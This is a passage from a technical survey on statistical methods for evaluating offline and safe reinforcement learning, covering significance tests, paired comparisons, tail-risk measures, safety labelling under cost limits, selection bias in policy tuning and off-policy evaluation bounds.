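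Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often six tests produce false positives when the permitted rate is 5%. They simulated runs from normal, two-peaked and skewed distributions, and also sampled from 192 real runs of each of two algorithms on HalfCheetah. The table includes the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all runs together and compares the ranks.

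| Test | Main assumption | When false positives exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Roughly normal scores | About 10% when a method's scores were skewed, at any number of runs |
| Permutation test | Identical distributions if there is no difference | Fewer than 10 runs |
| Bootstrap | The runs resemble the full distribution | Fewer than 50 runs |
| Mann–Whitney test | Same shape and spread | Skewed scores against symmetric ones, and worse with more runs |

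With two runs per method, an exact permutation test can never show a significant difference, because its smallest possible p-value is one in three. The study's version gave false positives in about 30% of comparisons in one setting, probably because of how it was programmed. The study recommends Welch's test, with a stricter significance level such as 1% when the scores may not be normally distributed.

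A t-test can miss rare failures because they skew the scores. Suppose that method A scores 0.6 in all ten runs, while method B scores 0.6 in nine runs and falls short by an amount L in the tenth. B's mean is then lower by L/10, and the standard error of the difference is also L/10, so t is 1 however large L is. The threshold for significance is 2.26, which B would reach only with four such failures in ten runs. A t-test that finds no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that two methods are equally safe.

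### Pairing runs by dataset

If each run uses a new dataset, an experimenter can give both methods the same datasets and compare them pair by pair. The differences then exclude the variation that affects both methods equally:

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y).$$

Here are invented normalised performances on five datasets of decreasing quality.

| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
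|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.53 without pairing and from 0.05 to 0.11 with pairing. Someone who wants to replace B with A and accepts a loss of at most 0.1 needs the whole interval to lie above −0.1, and only the paired interval does.

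Pairing can also reveal a difference between two methods whose intervals overlap. In another field, *PaperCritic* (2026) compares language models that review scientific papers. Its own model scored 45.1 (interval 39.2 to 50.8), and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1 (interval 34.1 to 44.1). Treating these scores as independent gives a difference of 6.0 ± 7.7, which includes zero. But both models reviewed the same papers, and resampling their results in pairs gave an interval of 0.3 to 11.8 for the difference, which excludes zero. This interval accounts only for the choice of test papers, not for variation between runs, because each result comes from a single run.

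Matching seed numbers does not create useful pairs of runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPU computations aren't fully repeatable. An unpaired test is appropriate when every run uses the same fixed dataset, as in the robot experiments of *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions*, because there is no variation between datasets for pairing to remove.

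### Tools for many tasks

A benchmark with M tasks and N runs per task gives MN normalised scores. Papers used to summarise them mostly by averaging each task's runs and taking the mean or median over tasks. A few tasks with huge scores can dominate the mean, while the median hardly changes even if a method scores zero on nearly half the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues propose these tools instead:

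- The **interquartile mean (IQM)** is the mean of the middle half of all MN scores.
- The **optimality gap** is the average shortfall from a target γ, usually 1. Scores above the target count as no shortfall, so a very good result on one task can't make up for a bad one elsewhere.
- A **performance profile** is a curve that shows, for every score τ, the share of runs above τ.
- The **probability of improvement** is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. For one task with N runs of X and K runs of Y, it is

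$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S(x_i, y_j),$$

where S is 1 if X's run scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

- The **stratified bootstrap** gives the intervals for these measures. It redraws runs separately within each task, so every resample contains all M tasks in their original proportions.

The stratified bootstrap treats the tasks as fixed and shows how the result might change with new runs. Resampling the tasks too estimates how the result might change on a different benchmark, and this gave much wider confidence intervals on Atari games.

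### What the tools changed

Agarwal and colleagues' main case study used Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They ran recent algorithms 100 times on each game, then sampled from those runs to simulate smaller experiments. For SPR, the median over five runs was on average 0.03 higher than the median over 100 runs, an error more than a third the size of SPR's 0.08 advantage over a competitor. The IQM changed by only 0.006 between three and 100 runs, while the median changed by 0.05. The results also suggested that DER was a better algorithm than OTR, although the published medians ranked OTR higher.

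On Procgen, a set of 16 games with ten runs each, the method UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% probability of improving on PLR, which it was reported to beat. Several other published improvements were only 50–70% likely. On six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above those they were reported to improve on.

In a comparison on 55 Atari games, the ranking of the methods IQN and Rainbow depended on which part of the score distribution was considered. IQN had more runs above twice the average human score, but Rainbow had more runs above most lower scores. A user who wants to avoid poor results would look at the lower part of the profile and might choose Rainbow.

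Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because readers often take "not significant" to mean "no difference". In their data, SPR's advantage over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but was clear with more. Colas and colleagues recommend tests, but the two positions differ little in practice. A 95% interval that excludes zero leads to the same decision as a test at the 5% level. The interval also shows how large a difference the experiment could have missed, which is often more important for a safety claim.

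### Use in offline papers of 2025 and 2026

Some recent offline RL papers use all of these statistical tools. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) plots performance profiles and reports the median, IQM and mean across its datasets. *ANCHOR* (2026) studies policies that train offline and then continue learning online. Over six tasks, its method's IQM success rate was 0.993 (interval 0.981 to 1.000), compared with 0.944 (0.879 to 0.972) for the best competing method. The paper also reports that every interval for the probability of improvement lies above 0.5, but notes that this doesn't establish a difference on any single task.

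Papers on offline learning with cost limits mostly report only means and standard deviations, and even the standard deviations are a recent addition. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) had to rerun a competing method because its published results had none. *Certified Safety Curation* gives bootstrap intervals, but for single tasks with five seeds, where they are least reliable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science, recommends paired runs and effect sizes with 95% intervals, which would clearly improve most of these tables.

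Evaluating safety would require more than the standard tools. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the IQM and performance profiles for general use but adds worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks. To find algorithms that work reliably, Jordan and colleagues similarly prefer a measure that includes the lower tail.

### A catastrophic run in each measure

The earlier ten-run example, with nine runs above the baseline and one at −1.8, shows why. A cautious method might instead have ten runs that score 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

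| Measure | Ten-run example | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| IQM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Probability of improvement over the other | 80% | 20% |
| Mean of the worst quarter of runs | −0.54 | 0.22 |
| Average shortfall from the baseline | 0.18 | 0 |

The method with the catastrophic run scores best on all four standard measures. Its IQM is well above its mean because the IQM excludes two runs at each end, including the one at −1.8. The IQM would be the same if that run had scored −1,000. On a benchmark with 38 tasks and three seeds, the IQM excludes the lowest 28 of 114 runs, so a method could fail in every run on nine tasks and the IQM would include none of those failures. *ANCHOR*'s success rate of 0.993 is likewise compatible with complete failure in nearly a quarter of the runs.

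The probability of improvement ignores the size of a loss, so the catastrophic run counts only as ten lost comparisons out of 100. The optimality gap includes the full loss, but no score on the baseline-to-optimum scale can exceed 1, so with a target of 1 the gap is just 1 minus the mean. Agarwal and colleagues allow other targets. With a target of 0, the gap measures the average shortfall from the baseline (last row of the table), which is much more useful for safety.

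They also suggest measuring progress on hard tasks by pooling all runs and taking the mean of the worst quarter, known as the 25%-CVaR. On a benchmark with many tasks, the worst quarter may consist of ordinary runs on difficult tasks, so the measure can overlook a rare failure on an easy one.

A performance profile keeps the information that a single summary loses. These are some points on the two curves:

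| Score τ | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-run example, share above τ | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Cautious method, share above τ | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The first method leads in the upper part of the score range, the cautious one leads in the lower part, and their curves cross in between. At τ = 0, the profile gives the share of runs above the baseline. But each run moves the curve by only 1/(MN). With 114 runs, one catastrophe is a step of 0.9 percentage points, which is hard to see in a plot, and if the axis starts at 0, the plot can't show how bad the run was. A separate profile for each task, extended down to the worst score, would make the step visible and show how bad the run was.

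### Comparing failure rates and tails

When the concern is how often training fails, an experimenter can compare the failure counts directly. Fisher's exact test assumes that the failures fall at random among all the runs of both methods. If one method has k failures in n runs and the other has none in n runs, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \binom{n}{k} \Big/ \binom{2n}{k},$$

which is close to 1/2ᵏ when n is large. One failure against none gives 0.5, which is no evidence at all. With 50 runs per method, it takes five failures against none to get below 0.05. A method that fails in 10% of its runs produces five failures in 50 runs on average, but one that fails in 1% needs about 500 runs, and the other method needs as many.

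Even large experiments may not distinguish similar failure rates. In Simão and colleagues' 1,000 helicopter runs on the smaller datasets, Soft-SPIBB beat the baseline 78.5% of the time with the similarity clone and 76.0% with the neural clone. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −1.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

Pairing the results by dataset could settle such a case. Suppose two methods train on the same 1,000 datasets and fail on 215 and 240 of them, with 200 failures in common. The first method then fails alone on 15 datasets and the second on 40. If the methods were equally reliable, each of these 55 failures would be equally likely to come from either method, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 1,000 experiments.

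Comparing CVaR values also captures the size of the failures, but needs many more runs than comparing means. For a tail that contains a share p of the outcomes, the variance of the estimate from n runs is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2 + (1-p)(q - \text{CVaR})^2}{np},$$

where q is the score that separates the tail from the rest and σ_tail is the standard deviation within the tail. For normally distributed scores, a 10%-CVaR needs 3.7 times as many runs as the mean for the same precision, and a 1%-CVaR needs 21 times as many. Rare catastrophic runs make the requirement larger still.

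The bootstrap works poorly in extreme tails because it can only resample observed runs. In the ten-run example, the 10%-CVaR is the worst run. About 35% of bootstrap samples omit that run, and the 95% interval is −1.8 to 0.6. With only the nine good runs, the interval would have been entirely above the baseline. A CVaR interval is more trustworthy when the tail contains many runs, so papers should report how many it contains.

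### Ranking methods labelled safe

The DSRL rule labels each method safe or unsafe by its average cost, then ranks the safe ones by reward. Measurement error in the cost can therefore disqualify the best method or put an unsafe one first. Suppose a method has a true normalised cost of 0.95 and its measured cost has a standard error of 0.1. The limit of 1 is half a standard error away, so if the errors are normal, the rule mislabels this method as unsafe 31% of the time, and with the same standard error it mislabels a method with a true cost of 1.05 as safe equally often.

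Under a stricter rule, a method would count as safe only if a one-sided 95% upper bound on its cost is within the limit. The two rules compare as follows for the same standard error.

| True normalised cost | Labelled safe by the mean | Labelled safe by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 13% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 5% |
| 1.05 | 31% | 1.6% |
| 1.20 | 2.3% | below 0.1% |

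The stricter rule rarely approves an unsafe method, but it rejects most methods just below the limit unless the experimenter adds runs. A paper can label a method "undecided" instead of "unsafe" when its interval includes the limit.

The label "undecided" would apply to many current results. In the tables of *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, both FOCAL and FISOR count as safe on all nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. With three runs, the upper bound is the mean plus 1.69 standard deviations, which exceeds the limit on three of the nine tasks for each method. For example, FISOR's cost on Walker2d is 0.97 ± 0.59, so the upper bound is nearly 2. Several of the results that pass have a cost of zero in all three runs, so their upper bound is also zero, but three runs can't rule out a rare failure.

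Ranking by reward makes labelling errors more harmful, because methods that ignore the cost limit can often earn more. Suppose five methods each have a true cost of 1.1, against a limit of 1, and all earn more than the only safe method. If the standard error is 0.1, each has a 16% chance of being labelled safe. The chance that at least one is labelled safe, and so takes first place, is 58%.

A safe method can also be wrongly labelled unsafe. On the CarRun task in the same paper, the Constrained Decision Transformer had a reward of 0.99 but was disqualified for its cost of 1.10 ± 0.31. The highest reward among the methods labelled safe was 0.92. A method with a true cost exactly at the limit would have a measured cost of 1.10 or higher in nearly a third of three-run experiments, so the data aren't sufficient to determine which method should rank first.

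More seeds help only if the reported averages are correct. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its first three seeds with all six and reports that the costs remain safe. On DroneCircle, the average normalised cost falls from 0.23 to 0.02. Costs can't be negative, so a six-run average that includes the original three runs must be at least about 0.11. Either the original seeds gave different results when rerun, or one of the figures is wrong. Both values are far below the limit, so the result still counts as safe, but publishing the score of every run would have cleared up the discrepancy.

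### Many tests at once

If two methods don't differ on any of 38 tasks, testing each task at the 5% level produces 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 86%. The FOCAL tables allow a new method to be compared with seven others on 26 tasks, which means 182 comparisons and, if no methods differ, about nine false positives on average.

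The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 38 tests, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/38, or about 0.0013. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Jordan and colleagues do the same for confidence intervals on eight algorithms in 14 environments, dividing the permitted error rate by 112.

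The correction makes differences hard to detect when there are few runs. With three seeds per method, a t-test needs a difference of about 6.5 standard deviations to reach the corrected threshold of 0.0013. A permutation test can't reach it with fewer than seven seeds per method.

*Certified Safety Curation* fixes the order of its tests in advance and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full permitted error rate instead of a share of it. This works because a false certificate is possible only if the first test of a selection that is too unsafe wrongly passes. The guarantee holds for one run on one task. With a permitted error rate of 10%, running the procedure once on each of 15 tasks could produce up to 1.5 false certificates on average.

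Counting tasks has the same problem as running many tests. *DexDICE* (2026), which learns from separate sets of high-performing and safe trajectories, reports that it met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks and was the best safe method on 19. These counts include some unsafe results labelled safe and some safe results labelled unsafe. With a cost limit of 1 and a standard error of 0.1 on each measurement, a method with a true cost of 1.05 on every task would count as safe on about 12 of the 38, while a method with a true cost of 0.95 would count as safe on only about 26.

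A sign test can replace 38 separate tests with a single test across the whole benchmark. Each task counts as a win for one of the two methods being compared. Equally good methods would each win about 19 of the 38 tasks, and 26 wins for either method are enough to claim a difference at the 5% level. The test assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful for pairs such as CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, and it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

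To name the particular tasks on which a method is safe, a researcher needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because each additional task is another chance of a false claim. Claiming that the method is safe on all 38 tasks requires no correction, as long as the method passes a test at the 5% level on every task. If it is actually unsafe on some task, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that task's test, so the chance of wrongly accepting the overall claim is also at most 5%.

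## Choosing which trained policy to score

Offline training usually produces many policies. A researcher who tries 30 hyperparameter settings and saves 100 checkpoints from each run has 3,000 policies, but the results table includes only one, or one per seed. The reported score depends partly on how the researcher chose that policy. Many researchers choose by running the candidates in the test environment, although offline learning is meant to avoid such access. A hospital that tried 30 policies on ten patients each would treat 300 patients with policies of unknown quality before choosing one.

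Jackson and colleagues argue that published scores are often not comparable because they reflect the amount of tuning as well as the algorithm. Some papers also use different hyperparameters for each task, which in their view amounts to proposing a different method each time. They distinguish four settings:

- **Zero-shot:** train one policy and deploy it without any trials.
- **Selection before deployment:** train several policies, try them in the environment and deploy the best one.
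- **Selection after deployment:** deploy one of several policies and switch between them according to how they perform.
- **Offline-to-online:** deploy one policy and continue training it on new data.

Many papers that present their results as purely offline are really in the second setting.

### The best of ten equal policies

Suppose that ten policies all have a true normalised performance of 0.5, and a researcher measures each with a standard error of 0.05. Some measurements will be too high and others too low, and the researcher keeps the highest. If the errors are normal, the expected score of the winner is

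$$0.5 + 1.54 \times 0.05 = 0.58,$$

where 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner appears 0.08 better than it is. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates:

| Policies compared | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overstatement | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

A method tuned over 30 settings therefore has an advantage of about 0.07 over an equally good method tuned over two.

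If the policies differ in true value, part of the winner's lead is real. When the true values and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring of ten policies appears, on average, 0.11 above the mean policy but is actually about 0.05 above it. Scoring the winner again on fresh episodes removes the overstatement, but the winner still has the advantage of having been chosen from ten policies.

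The same bias affects costs, much as it does when several unsafe methods are ranked against each other. If ten settings of one method all have a true cost one standard error above the limit, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will have an estimated cost within the limit.

### Scores by number of policies tried

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov propose reporting a score for each number of policies that a user could afford to try. Their measure, expected online performance, is the expected value of the best of b randomly chosen policies:

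$$\theta_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V(\pi_1), \dots, V(\pi_b))\big],$$

where V is the result of running a policy in the environment. A researcher who has already run N policies can estimate it for every b without any new experiments. With the results sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

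The term in brackets is the probability that the i-th lowest result is the best of b random draws. For four policies that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.50 for one draw and 0.63 for two. For four draws it is 0.72 rather than 0.8, because the same policy can be drawn more than once.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the formula to another group's published results on the Hopper robot. BC stands for behavioural cloning, and the other four are offline learning algorithms.

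| Method | 1 policy tried | 3 policies | 8 policies | All settings | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

CQL is far ahead of cloning in the "all settings" column, the only one an ordinary results table would show, but there were 30 CQL settings to choose from and only three for cloning. A user who can try only one policy would do about equally well with either, and one who can try three would do slightly better with cloning. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses as the number of tries increases. On energy management, finance and industrial control tasks, where Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave every method the same number of settings, cloning was again competitive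 when users could try only a few policies.

This measure counts policies, not episodes. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged each result in their experiments over 100 episodes and three seeds, so even a budget of one policy involves a lot of access to the environment.

They also warn that the measure is of limited use where risk matters, because it depends only on the maximum. For example, an erratic method whose policies score 0.8 half the time and −1 the other half can reach a higher maximum than a steady method whose policies all score 0.5, even though half of the erratic method's policies score below the baseline's 0.

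| Policies tried | Steady method | Erratic method | Erratic policies tried that are worse than the baseline, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 4 |

With three or more tries, the erratic method has the better score, and the harm done by its failed policies doesn't reduce that score.

### The Clean Slate procedure

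Jackson and colleagues count single episodes instead of policies. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same for all datasets. Their procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw hyperparameter settings at random from the range, train one policy with each, run every policy for many episodes and store the returns. Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per method and dataset.
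2. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random and simulate a user who tunes by trial. In each trial, the user runs one policy for one episode, which the simulation imitates by drawing one of its stored returns.
3. After each trial, take the policy that now looks best to the user and record its true average return.
4. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average result against the number of trials.

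The recorded score has almost no selection bias because it is the policy's average over all its stored episodes, rather than the few lucky returns that led the user to choose it.

A bandit algorithm decides which policy to try next. The default is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to the average return of policies with few trials. In its standard form, for returns between 0 and 1, it picks the policy with the highest value of

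$$\bar{x}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_k}},$$

where x̄ₖ is the average return of policy k so far, nₖ its number of trials and n the total number of trials. Suppose that after 15 trials policy A has averaged 0.6 over 12 episodes and policy B 0.5 over three. Their values are 1.27 and 1.84, so the algorithm tries B next, because it knows less about B.

Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets and found no overall winner. ReBRAC had the top score for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Each did worse than other methods on its remaining datasets. On tasks other than simulated locomotion, three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning. The papers that introduced these three methods had tested them only on locomotion.

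This result is less favourable to cloning than Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different datasets and the earlier one included neither ReBRAC nor IQL. In both, the ranking depends on how many trials the user can run.

More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. On one Hopper dataset, ReBRAC produced a group of policies with a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies. Suppose four good policies always return 90, and four distractors return 100 or 50 with equal probability, for an average of 75. A user who tries one policy at random and keeps it has a 50% chance of choosing a distractor. A user who tries each policy once will prefer a distractor unless all four return 50, so the chance rises to 94%. Further trials correct the mistake as the distractors' averages settle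 near 75. The choice worsened more when the simulated user had more policies to choose from, so someone with few trials should start with few candidates.

Distractors matter for safety because a policy with a higher maximum and a lower average must have some worse episodes. A short trial period can therefore favour riskier policies.

The 95% intervals on the published curves cover only the variation between simulations, and all 500 simulations draw on the same 20 policies. Running more simulations would narrow the intervals, but training another 20 policies could still shift the whole curve.

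### Stopping at an arbitrary checkpoint

By contrast, *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020) at Siemens, argues that nobody can choose a policy offline much better than at random. It therefore pools all the policies from the last 10% of training over ten seeds and reports the 10th percentile of their performance. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* later used the same measure with five seeds.

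An invented example shows how this differs from reporting the best or the final checkpoint. Five runs each have ten evaluations in the last 10% of training. Four runs score 0.6 every time. The fifth is unstable and scores 0.7 four times and −0.5 six times.

| Reported measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint of each run, averaged | 0.62 |
| Final checkpoint of each run, averaged | 0.62 or 0.38 |
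| Mean of all 50 evaluations | 0.48 |
| 10th percentile of all 50 evaluations | −0.50 |

The best-checkpoint score makes the unstable run look like the best of the five. A user could obtain that score only by testing every checkpoint in the environment.

The final checkpoint is a fair choice if the researcher fixed the length of training in advance, because a user can follow the same rule without any trials. If the researcher chose the length after looking at the evaluations, the selection bias returns. Even with a fixed length, each run contributes only one value, so the score depends on whether an unstable run happened to end on a good or bad checkpoint.

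The 10th percentile shows the instability, but if four evaluations had been bad instead of six, it would be 0.6 and would not show the problem.

The measure did expose a failure in the 2022 comparison, which used a simulated industrial plant where all returns are negative. A method called WSBC did best on five of the six datasets collected with a mediocre controller, with scores between about −63 and −71. On the sixth it scored −243, worse than seven of the other eight methods. About a tenth of its late evaluations on that dataset must have been that bad or worse, and these could all have come from half the checkpoints of a single run. If the bad evaluations were near −243 and the rest near −66, the mean would be about −84, which would not stand out in the table of results.

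The printed standard errors are probably too small. For the BCQ algorithm on one of these datasets, the 2020 paper reports −106.7 ± 2.4, while the 2022 comparison reports −125 ± 4, taken from the 2020 paper's later journal version. The two figures are nearly four standard errors apart. The experiment may have changed between versions, but checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so an error estimate that treats them as independent will be too small.

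Pooling checkpoints doesn't remove the need to choose hyperparameters. A researcher could also draw them at random from a fixed range, as in the Clean Slate procedure, and report the lower tail over hyperparameters, seeds and late checkpoints together. This would apply to a user who can't run any trials and has no other way to choose.

### Trials that go wrong

The Clean Slate bandit starts by running every candidate once. If a fifth of a method's policies are unsafe, a user with eight candidates has an 83% chance of running at least one unsafe policy in the first eight episodes.

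*Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a user can avoid many of the bad trials. Its method, A-OPS, starts with an estimate of each policy's value from the logged data. It assumes that policies choosing similar actions in the logged states will have similar returns. A bad episode then lowers the predictions for all similar policies, so the user doesn't have to try each of them. A UCB rule uses these predictions to choose which policy to try next.

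Konyushkova and colleagues measured how often each method for choosing which policy to run picked one of the worst 10% of the candidates. All three methods in the table started with the same estimates from the log.

| Choice of trials | Simulated control tasks | Simulated robot arm | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| UCB, each policy treated separately | 7.7% | 5.4% | 9% |
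| A-OPS | 1.3% | 0.17% | 1.4% |

In 1,000 trials on the control tasks, random choice would run one of these policies about 120 times and A-OPS about 13 times. A-OPS ran the single worst policy in 0.14% of trials on these tasks, compared with 2% for random choice, even though it is designed only to find the best policy quickly.

These figures measure low returns, not safety violations. "Worst" is relative to the other candidates, so if 40% of them are unsafe, most of the unsafe ones lie outside the worst tenth. A policy can also earn a high return while breaking a cost limit. Konyushkova and colleagues say they don't address safety explicitly and assume that the hardware enforces it. If a policy acts dangerously, a safety controller ends the episode early, and the low return makes A-OPS less likely to try that policy again. For the many applications without such a controller, they suggest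 search methods that respect safety constraints while looking for the best policy.

They also used parts of A-OPS to choose a checkpoint for a real robot arm that stacks objects. The method picked five of 69 checkpoints of the best existing policy to test, and all five had higher measured returns than the version in use, by 1.55% to 4.95%. The 4.95% is probably too high because it is the best of five measurements, but the average gain of 3.1% doesn't have that problem. The robot had to run only five of the 69 checkpoints, which greatly reduces the total risk if every trial carries some risk.

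### What a tuning score should count

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count the policies tried, Jackson and colleagues count the episodes, and Konyushkova and colleagues measure how far the final choice falls short of the best candidate. None of these scores charges a method for violations during the trials. A score that did could add them to the violations expected after deployment:

$$\text{total violations} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[C_i > \kappa] \;+\; H\, v(\hat\pi_N).$$

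Here Cᵢ is the cost of the i-th trial episode, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if that cost exceeds the limit κ and 0 otherwise. The policy chosen after N trials is π̂_N, v is its violation rate, and H is the number of episodes the organisation will use it for.

Suppose a policy chosen without trials exceeds the limit in 3% of episodes. With 40 trials, six of which exceed the limit, the user finds a policy that exceeds it in 1%. Counting those six violations, the trials raise the expected total from three to seven over H = 100 episodes of use. The expected totals are equal at H = 300, and at H = 10,000 the trials reduce the total from 300 to 106. A user therefore can't determine which option is safer from a score that ignores H.

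The sum weights all violations equally, which may give those during trials too much or too little weight. A violation during a trial may do less damage if an engineer is ready to stop the machine. If even one violation is unacceptable, fewer violations later can't justify the trials, and only a method that is safe without them is acceptable. If safety is defined relative to a baseline, the trial term could instead add up how far the value of each policy tried falls below the baseline's.

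The Clean Slate procedure already stores the return of every episode. If researchers also stored each episode's cost, they could use the same simulations to report the chosen policy's return, its cost and the violations so far for each number of trials. This would take little extra work and no further training.

Those simulations could also show the risk of a bad choice. Jackson and colleagues report the mean over 500 simulated users, but an organisation usually tunes once, so the mean of the worst 10% of the simulations would be more informative about safety. The left end of that curve deserves the most attention because it shows the score an organisation would get if it couldn't select between policies. After a single trial, the user has tested only one policy, chosen at random.

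## Bounding performance from logged data alone

An organisation that can't run any trials of a new policy, and has no simulator it trusts, must predict the policy's return from episodes that a different policy produced. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. To support a safety claim, the organisation also needs a lower bound on the return, or an upper bound on the cost, that holds with a stated probability.

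### Reweighting the log

Suppose a clinic gives drug A to 80% of its patients and drug B to 20%, at random. In a log of 1,000 patients, 400 of the 800 on drug A recovered and 120 of the 200 on drug B, or 52% overall. A proposed policy would give A to 20% and B to 80%. Patients on A are therefore four times too common in the log, and patients on B four times too rare. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each patient on A a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each patient on B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4:

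$$\frac{400 \times 0.25 + 120 \times 4}{1000} = 0.58.$$

In general, with μ for the behaviour policy, π for the new one and r(a) for the average reward of action a,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a \mu(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\, r(a).$$

The left side is the new policy's expected reward. The right side is an average over the behaviour policy's actions, so it can be estimated from the log.

For a whole episode, the weight is the probability of the episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Both probabilities contain the same transition probabilities of the environment, which cancel, so only the actions remain:

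$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The estimated value is the average of w times the return, and it needs no model of the environment. But w is a product with one factor per decision, so it can become very large or very small. If the clinic chose between the drugs ten times for each patient, a patient who got B every time would have a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Such patients would make up 11% of all patients under the new policy, but only one in ten million under the old one. A typical logged patient gets A eight times and B twice, and has a weight of 0.0002. In a log of 1,000 patients, only about six got B at least six times, but such patients would make up 97% of all patients under the new policy. The expected weight is 1, but the average over 1,000 patients has a standard error of 11.5.

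*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes several estimators with less variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions up to that step, since later actions can't have affected it. Self-normalised versions divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which introduces some bias. Marginal importance sampling replaces the product of per-step ratios with a single ratio of how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. That ratio doesn't grow with the length of the episode, but the evaluator has to estimate it.

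The direct method fits a Q-function for the new policy to the log and averages its predictions for the starting states, without using weights. An inaccurate Q-function therefore biases the result. A doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and adds a weighted average of their errors. If a model of the one-step clinic predicts recovery rates of 50% on A and 70% on B, the direct method gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. The prediction for B is 0.1 too high, so the correction is 200 × 4 × (−0.1) / 1000 = −0.08, and the doubly robust estimate is the correct 0.58.

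### From an estimate to a floor

Hoeffding's inequality turns an importance-sampling estimate into a guarantee. If weighted returns lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi) - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where V is the true value, V̂ the estimate and n the number of logged episodes. With returns between 0 and 1, weights of up to 5, 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 5 × √(3.00/2000) = 0.19. An estimate of 0.60 therefore guarantees only 0.41. If the baseline is worth 0.50, the new policy looks better but the user can't claim that it is. Proving it at the same estimate would take about 3,750 episodes.

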